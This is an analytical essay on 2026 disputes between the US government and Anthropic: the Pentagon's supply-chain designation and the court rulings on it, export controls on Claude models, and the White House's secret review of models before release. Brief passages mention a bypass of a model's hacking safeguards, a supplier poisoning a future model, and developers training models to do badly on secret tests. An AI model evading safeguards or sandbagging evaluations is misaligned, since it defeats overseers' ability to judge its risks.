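Several months before Amodei asked governments to restrain AI companies, his own company, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from the federal government and from every business that supplies the armed forces.

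The public argument combined three questions that need separate answers: whether a company may put conditions on what it sells to the military, how much surveillance the law should allow, and what the government may do to a company that turns it down. Some people who sided with the Pentagon about the conditions objected to the punishment.

### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government and Anthropic got on well at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis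 of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar language into every AI contract.

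Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that some of it was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, might prove critical to national defence. But he thought current models were too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve the models.

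Two conversations made officials suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. In January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic official discussed the operation with an executive at Palantir, which supplied Claude to the military. A Semafor report, quoted by the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, said the Palantir executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had objected. Having to call for an exception is the more serious issue, because no commander wants to phone a supplier during an attack.

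On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That night, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement for classified work. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael, who had just described Anthropic in a memo as an "unacceptable national security threat", emailed Amodei that the two sides were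 "very close" to a deal.

### The Defense Production Act threat

The Defense Production Act lets a president make a company accept government orders ahead of its other customers. It is uncertain how far this power extends over an AI company. In Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks it depends on what the government demands. An order to supply the existing Claude without the contract terms would look fairly ordinary. An order to train a new Claude without its safeguards seems much harder to defend, because it would force Anthropic to make something it does not sell.

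Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They weren't quite contradictory, since an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and such a supplier is most dangerous when the army depends on it. But Hegseth had not complained at the meeting that Claude was unsafe, and he let the military keep using it for up to six months. In the end he did not invoke the act.

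### What the designation does

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one in 2010, fearing that suppliers might slip malicious code into military systems. That law applies where an "adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system, such as one that runs weapons or handles intelligence. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly, and companies must challenge a decision under it in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

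Under either law, the Pentagon can keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems, even when another contractor would have supplied them, but it can't forbid contractors to deal with that supplier in the rest of their business. Amazon, for example, could still host Claude for other customers as long as it kept Claude out of its Pentagon work. Hegseth's post went much further, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported it.

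| Measure | What it would stop | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Any federal agency using Anthropic's products | A California court found it unlawful |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | The same court found it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic supplying national security systems | The same court set it aside |
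| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon using Claude, and contractors using it on defence contracts | In force, but Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that officials usually apply the label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments. Amodei said no American company had ever received it. Commentators often named Huawei as the typical target, though Congress barred it from federal contracts through a separate statute. The first public order under the 2018 act, in September 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss software company.

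Anthropic estimated that the punishment would cost it far more than the loss of a contract. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and the company expected the full set of measures to cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times as much. The California court suspended the measures before anyone could check that forecast.

### The two rulings

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it publicly. Much of her evidence came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In it he said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

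The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. An installed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before replacing the old one. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that the same was true of many other suppliers, and that the 2010 law was about covert attacks, not open contract disputes.

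The D.C. Circuit was friendlier to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the second designation, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the needs of an army at war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that the military cannot use the same model for ever, and that Anthropic shapes each new one through training. He also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulation.

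Katsas is right that control over training gives a developer some power over its customers. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a refusal in wartime could get people killed. However, every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reading the Pentagon could probably designate any of them.

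Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in dissent. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that manipulation under the law required deception. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise thinks the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

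Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026). The court had not decided by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

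The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. Neither court had to decide whether the two uses the company refused to allow were a good idea.

### May a supplier set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that Trump and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would decide what the armed forces do. Karp had used the same argument against Google's engineers.

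Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, added a practical objection, quoted by Thompson, that words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are vague. If a contract forbids autonomous weapons except for defence, somebody has to decide whether protecting a ship off an enemy's coast counts as defence. Luckey thinks that person should answer to voters. This is a good argument against vague contract terms, but "lawful" is not much clearer, and under the Pentagon's wording, the department's own lawyers would usually decide what is lawful.

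Thompson agreed with Luckey but made what he called a "more basic and brutal" argument. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasoned, then Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the American military, and no state will tolerate that. Unless the company accepts a subordinate position and lets Congress and the president decide how its AI is used, he argued, the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson was describing how he expects states to behave, and did not want Anthropic destroyed.

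Thompson's argument depends on AI becoming more powerful, since he concedes that today's models do not rival the military. If they ever do, the state will need some control over every frontier developer, including those that accept all of its contract terms. Congress could provide that control by law, with hearings and appeals. His reasoning is therefore a better case for regulating the whole industry than for punishing one company over two contract terms. The Pentagon also remained free to buy from Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic was not trying to command anyone.

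Dean Ball generally distrusts state control of AI, but he thought the administration had a point. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, from March 2026, he observed that defence contracts routinely limit how the military may use a product. A manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions, and a satellite company may exclude certain countries. But he distinguished technical limits, such as the altitude at which a jet is safe, from policies about where it should fly, and he thought the military should probably not accept policies from its suppliers. By that test, Amodei's refusal over autonomous weapons was close to an ordinary warranty, while his refusal over surveillance was a policy. But it is hard to call either restriction outrageous, because the Trump administration had accepted both in July 2025.

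### What "lawful" surveillance includes

The Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted Claude only for lawful purposes. Amodei replied that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Before AI, such records were hard to exploit because someone had to read them.

Suppose an agency buys the location records of a million phones, and an analyst needs an hour to work out each owner's job, friends, church and doctor. The whole set would take 500 analysts a year and cost about $50 million at $100,000 each. A model that did the same work for ten cents a person would cost $100,000. These invented figures illustrate why a purchase that was lawful and fairly harmless ten years ago may not be harmless now. Thompson shares this worry and notes that the National Security Agency, which has interpreted surveillance law aggressively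 in the past, is part of the Defense Department.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* adds that the word "lawful" protects people only if officials obey the law, and doubts that this administration will. But another contract term could hardly solve that problem, particularly if the company cannot enforce it.

No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restraint has been a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department can rewrite its own directives, so a promise to stay within the law does little to limit how it uses these weapons.

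Ball and Thompson both think such limits belong in legislation, although Ball says passing a law has become "increasingly a joke" in Washington. He still praised the AI companies for caring about the two limits. But a clause in one company's contract is a poor substitute for a law, because it stops applying when the customer changes supplier. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was changing supplier in September. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same purposes.

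### Refusing to buy and punishing the seller

Ball thought the Pentagon should have cancelled its contract with Anthropic and given its reasons. If the Pentagon worried that Claude might reach it through another contractor, it could have written a procurement rule against suppliers who impose policy limits on classified work. Anthropic would then have lost only its military business. Instead, Hegseth announced that he would cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Ball called this an attempt at "corporate murder", since on a plain reading the ban included the companies that sell chips and computing power to Anthropic.

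Ball saw the government's treatment of Anthropic as an attack on private property. If the military asked Google for the search history of every user in the world, and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, Google would be paid but could not set terms or decline to sell. Ball saw no difference in principle between this and what had happened to Anthropic. He also expected investors to demand higher returns from AI companies if the government could ruin one over a contract, which would leave America with fewer data centres.

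His argument is strong against Hegseth's post but weaker against the designation that survives. That designation keeps Claude out of military work and leaves Anthropic's other business alone, so its practical effect is close to that of the procurement rule Ball proposed. It still differs in labeling a company a threat to national security and in the precedent it sets. A procurement rule would also have applied equally to every supplier, and suppliers would have known in advance what to expect.

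Farrell addressed people who might enjoy seeing Anthropic punished. He argued that governments increasingly rely on private companies for their basic functions, so a president who wants complete authority has to discipline those companies. Elon Musk and Alex Karp run some of the most essential ones. If Trump established that he could dictate terms under the Defense Production Act, a future "President AOC" (Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez) could do the same to Musk's SpaceX or Karp's Palantir. Farrell recalled that during the Ukraine war a senior Pentagon official had to plead with Musk to keep the Starlink satellite service running. If that precedent had existed, the official might not have needed to plead.

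Trump did not use the act, but the D.C. Circuit's decision gives Farrell's warning a firmer basis than it had in February. If motive does not matter, a Democratic secretary could argue that a satellite company that limits where its service works is manipulating the service to deny its use. Musk's lawyers could take several of their best answers from Henderson's dissent. Some Democrats may like that prospect, and Farrell conceded that such powers could help a later administration undo corruption, but the powers would still be arbitrary and the next president would inherit them.

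### Who took which side

The sides taken in the D.C. Circuit briefs do not match the sides in the debate over regulation. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, retired senior military officers and a group of Catholic theologians among Anthropic's supporters. The America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, claims to have filed the only brief supporting the government. The institute argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

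Libertarians had the easiest choice, and they could object without liking Anthropic's views on AI safety. Londoño had warned that an agency able to hold back products could punish companies the government disliked, and now the government had found a way to punish them without a licensing agency. Cato joined free-speech groups in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) filed its own brief.

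Investors were less united. Luckey, whose company a16z has backed, defended the Pentagon's position on the contract. The investment firm Omidyar Network and several funds that invest for social purposes sided with Anthropic, and the venture firm Fifty Years joined Ball on another brief. If the institute's claim is correct, no venture firm filed a brief for the government, although many own shares in its suppliers.

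On the populist right, most of Trump's supporters applauded the designation, according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*. Hegseth had written for that audience, promising that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Populists who distrust technology companies could reasonably welcome that promise, but they have less reason to welcome surveillance powers that a Democratic administration could use against them.

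Anthropic's rivals gained business but became somewhat less secure themselves. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities. The main technology trade associations also filed one, because their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Companies that depend on the Pentagon had good reason to object through a trade association rather than in their own names.

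The government did not follow its own boycott consistently. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, while government lawyers were still defending Trump's order to stop using the company's products. Two months later the Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's newest models, under export-control law unrelated to the Pentagon's contract.

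## Who decides when a model is released

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their models before release. The order disclaimed any power to license them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, and by the end of the month the administration had made Anthropic withdraw one model from public use and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. Libertarians and liberals now call the result licensing, which the White House denies.

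### The order Trump postponed

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, with AI executives in the Oval Office. That version invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. According to Lennett, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against it overnight, and Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump cancelled the ceremony. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

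Twelve days later he signed the order without a ceremony, with the 90 days cut to 30. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) says that he also added the clause disclaiming licensing, but Lennett reports that the May draft already ruled it out. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* compared the order with a leaked draft and found only one notable change, the shorter period, so Lennett is probably right. If so, the administration had given up on formal licensing before the executives complained.

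Under section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer may:

- ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30-day period therefore comes before the release to selected partners, and the order does not limit how long the public may then wait. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

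Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit is narrower than it seems, because it applies only to what officials can do under section 3. An agency can still use powers that Congress gave it in other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves.

CSIS expected the order to change little, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. The law firm Skadden was less sure that companies would feel free to decline. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that those that did might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

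Cato's Juan Londoño called the order "a step in the right direction" but worried about the NSA director's discretion. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" it against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. The government soon acted against Anthropic, although it used a different power.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions on hacking, only to a limited group. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company it would need a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, used either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

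Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official says the company did not take the government's concerns seriously, although officials had told it that Fable would be the first test of Trump's order. A source close to Anthropic replies that the company received no details on the first call, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

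Sacks, who had left the White House in March, said the bypass could make Fable work as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company doubted that any developer could make its safeguards perfect, and argued that nobody could release a new model if one narrow bypass justified a recall.

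Outsiders cannot settle this without the government's evidence. But an export control was a strange remedy on either account. If Fable really could serve as a cyberweapon, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one, and the letter left Americans free to do so. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that a control on foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The letter makes more sense if officials expected Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone, as Chilson and Thierer suspected in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*

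In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026). The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not mention Fable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

### Is using a model an export?

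Lutnick's first letter was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

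Section 744.22(b) is a poor fit for the letter, which treated an accountant in Toronto the same as someone working for Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the department had some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but it found no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

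The 2018 act is broader, but it still concerns exports. A Fable user types a request and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the bureau still had them on its website in June.

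The rule on deemed exports does not obviously help the government either. It treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that a user can extract a model's abilities by "distillation", which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make an ordinary conversation with Fable a deemed export.

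Rozenshtein also suggested that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, might themselves count as controlled technology. This is a better argument for making Anthropic block such answers than for restricting the whole model, but the letter named the models themselves. Rozenshtein thought the government's legal position was plausible, but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard and Mayer Brown analyses, which could draw on its text, are more sceptical.

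Congress has also acted as if the department lacked this power. When Lutnick sent his letter, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote use, had passed the House but was still pending. This weakens the department's claim that it already had the power, but doesn't disprove it, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

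The government would have had a stronger case for controlling the weights themselves, because anyone who obtains them can run the model. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had covered some model weights, but the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that Fable's answers were informational material, which American sanctions law protects from some controls. The government lifted the restrictions a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The legal question remains open, and the department could send another letter.

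### OpenAI's limited release

In late June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and did not need to send a letter. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, the company did not want government control over access to become "the long-term default".

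CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model widely, and the company did so the next day.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. He gives most weight to the export controls on Anthropic, and says OpenAI's clearance formalised the practice of government approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and drew the obvious conclusion. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI might have accepted some delay anyway. A source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next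 model release* (2026) that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic lost access to its models.

A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases. The denial is accurate in a narrow sense, because no law required OpenAI to wait. But a review is voluntary only if a company can refuse it without being punished, and in June 2026 the only company that officials accused of refusing a request lost its product within hours. Fortune (2026) concluded that the United States was still running "what is essentially a licensing regime" even after the controls on Anthropic ended. A scholar at the American Enterprise Institute also described "an ad hoc licensing regime" in an essay for the institute.

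### Gold Eagle and the secret framework

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's order called for. It collects reports of flaws, checks them and decides which to fix first. AI models can now find flaws faster than companies can repair them, and several companies may waste time scanning the same program. The Treasury runs Gold Eagle with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The White House (2026) said it was already taking reports.

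Gold Eagle is the least controversial part of the order. K&L Gates (2026), a law firm, notes that taking part is voluntary and that the clearinghouse is separate from the review of frontier models. Gold Eagle also weakens the case for holding models back. The danger from a model that finds flaws depends partly on how long those flaws go unfixed, so faster repairs make an early release safer.

That same week CNBC reported that officials had begun to decide which companies got early access to the most powerful models. Its story, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), explains that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Early access is valuable because a bank that can search its own software with Mythos a month before its competitors is safer for that month,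 and a security company with the same head start can win customers.

On 4 August the White House showed the companies its framework for reviewing models but declined to publish it. The framework is unclassified, although the tests and the threshold for covered models are classified. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

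Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but defines neither condition clearly. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. While officials examine the model, the company must keep it in a secure environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

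The limit on employees could matter more than the 30 days because it restricts a company's own use of an unreleased model. Such use led to the attack on Hugging Face, and most release rules don't cover it. But the limit starts only when the model is almost finished, and by then the company may have been using it for months.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which spares their developers some trouble, but some developers fear that customers will prefer closed models with what looks like government approval. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of left and right wants the White House to publish the text. In regulatory capture, companies normally influence rules that everyone can read, but here the largest companies commented on a draft that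 many smaller ones had never seen, and they could plan their releases around it.

Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach". Warner had welcomed the June order but complained that Trump was late in rebuilding something he had hastily dismantled.

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters because the British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. As of early December, no published federal rule requires approval before a release. Outsiders cannot reliably tell which of the autumn's models went through the review, or whether officials delayed any of them.

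### How the camps reacted

Libertarians objected to the controls on Anthropic even though many of them dislike the company. Thierer wrote that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, but he called the letter a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. By August he was telling Nolan that Trump's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" might prove more burdensome than anything Biden had done. The events of June make this a fair judgement, because Biden's order required companies to report their tests but never took a model away from its users.

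In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball explained the episode by imagining an America with a large drug industry and no regulator, where officials boast that they do not license medicines. A company announces a drug that cures a cancer at one dose but kills at a slightly higher one, and decides to sell it only to approved patients. The government nervously offers companies a voluntary safety review, then a few weeks later restricts a drug so severely that nearly every expert is baffled. Ball thought the old system had been far too lax for the risks and the new one was incomprehensibly strict.

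The story explains why so many people who disagree about regulation disliked what happened. Someone can want a drug regulator and still object to one that has no published standards and starts work on a Friday evening. But the story leaves out that a company can study a drug's lethal dose before selling it, while a new way around a model's safeguards may appear after millions of people have begun to use it. Even with a good review before release, a company would sometimes need to recall a model.

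Ball had already announced that he was joining OpenAI, and so had a stake in the argument, when he published his second essay, *What Should Be Done*, in Hyperdimensional. He argued that the June order claimed to be voluntary but had created an involuntary approval system, and he complained that nobody knew what the government wanted. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he added that developers make most of their profit in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, 18 days without a product take up a tenth of it, and a 30-day review takes up about a sixth. A review that overlaps with other launch preparations would take up less. Ball also said that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve only the hundred or so companies that Washington approves.

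Sacks's position is harder to follow. On 13 June he accused Anthropic of recklessly releasing Fable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), and he described the export control as a last resort. About two weeks later, after the administration had also asked OpenAI to wait, he warned against departing from Trump's policy of favouring innovation: "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." The power he had defended when officials used it against Anthropic has no clear limits and is hard to confine to one company, though he could argue that one company's bad behaviour did not justify restricting the others.

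Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported mixed reactions from business. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for AI companies, because investors pay less for a business that cannot choose when to sell its product. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, feared they would end the leapfrogging between developers that had driven progress. Dan Shipper of the AI company Every thought the government's involvement was "super important" if it could balance safety against access. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted clear regulation and complained of "a moving target".

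Dominance nationalists have their own reason for doubt. Axios mentions two evaluations in which Chinese models had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If those evaluations are right, keeping an American model from foreigners protects little, since they can use a Chinese one. Restricting access also drives customers towards China, whereas Sacks and Lutnick wanted chip sales to do the opposite. However, the evaluations may not have covered Mythos 5, because so few people had access to it.

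Anthropic had asked for the government to have a power like the one it used, but Amodei's June essay had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In its statement of 12 June, the company repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but through a process set out in a statute. These positions are consistent, since a company can support such a power and still object when the government won't say what standard it is applying. Chilson and Thierer suspected that the episode would still help Anthropic by making an FDA-style licence look moderate in comparison.

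### What a lawful and predictable review would need

Congress would first have to give an agency power over the release of models. Export law is a poor substitute even where it applies, because it separates users by nationality, and a dangerous model is dangerous whoever uses it. A statute could instead let the agency suspend a particular ability of a model, or limit the model to certain users, without requiring the company to check their nationality.

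The statute would also have to define what counts as too dangerous. Just Security's essay on the June order argues that hacking is a good place to start, because a model either exploits a given flaw or it doesn't. Officials have a decent reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to do badly on them and so appear harmless. They have much less reason to hide the standard. A developer that knew the standard could run similar tests months earlier and fix its model before anyone had to delay its release.

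A published standard should apply to every model with the same abilities. Anthropic claimed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable. The government may have had a good answer to this, but it was not required to give one. If the law required written reasons, with any secret parts shown only to a judge, officials would have to explain why they had restricted one company and not its competitor. Conner imagines a president who, before an election, counts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this administration chose partners for political reasons, but that is hard to rule out because its list is secret.

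Courts alone would be too slow. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, a judge took 17 days to block it, which is quick for a federal court but almost as long as the export controls lasted (18 days). An emergency order should therefore lapse after a week or two unless a judge extends it. For ordinary reviews, a fixed deadline like the one in the proposal for CAISI tests would serve the same purpose.

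People disagree more about who should run the review. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, but it does much of its work in secret. Representative Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act would let the federal government suspend a dangerous model, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA could run the tests and a civilian official could make the decision, so that the review would use the NSA's expertise and Congress could call the official to testify.

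Some libertarians will think such a law worse than the problem. In their view, an improvised restriction ends when the politics change, and this one ended within three weeks, while a licensing agency may last for generations and expand what it regulates. But the June controls ended quickly because Anthropic was rich, famous and able to send its senior staff to Washington. A smaller developer that received the same letter might have run out of money before the controls ended. The libertarians have a point about permanence, though Congress could limit that risk by making the law expire after a few years, as the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would.

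No such law would work equally well for every model. The government could order Anthropic to switch off Fable because Anthropic ran it. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, so any check has to come before release. The August framework apparently leaves these models out. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, such as Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, and these companies would not need the US government's permission to publish them.

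## Voters, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Only Congress can create a lasting federal review of frontier models, and its members answer to voters and often depend on donors. In 2025 and 2026, most Americans told pollsters they wanted safety rules for AI, while a group of investors and technology executives gave more than $100 million to a campaign network that favored light rules. The November 2026 elections were the first in which both public opinion and this money had a real chance to influence the results.

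### What people tell pollsters

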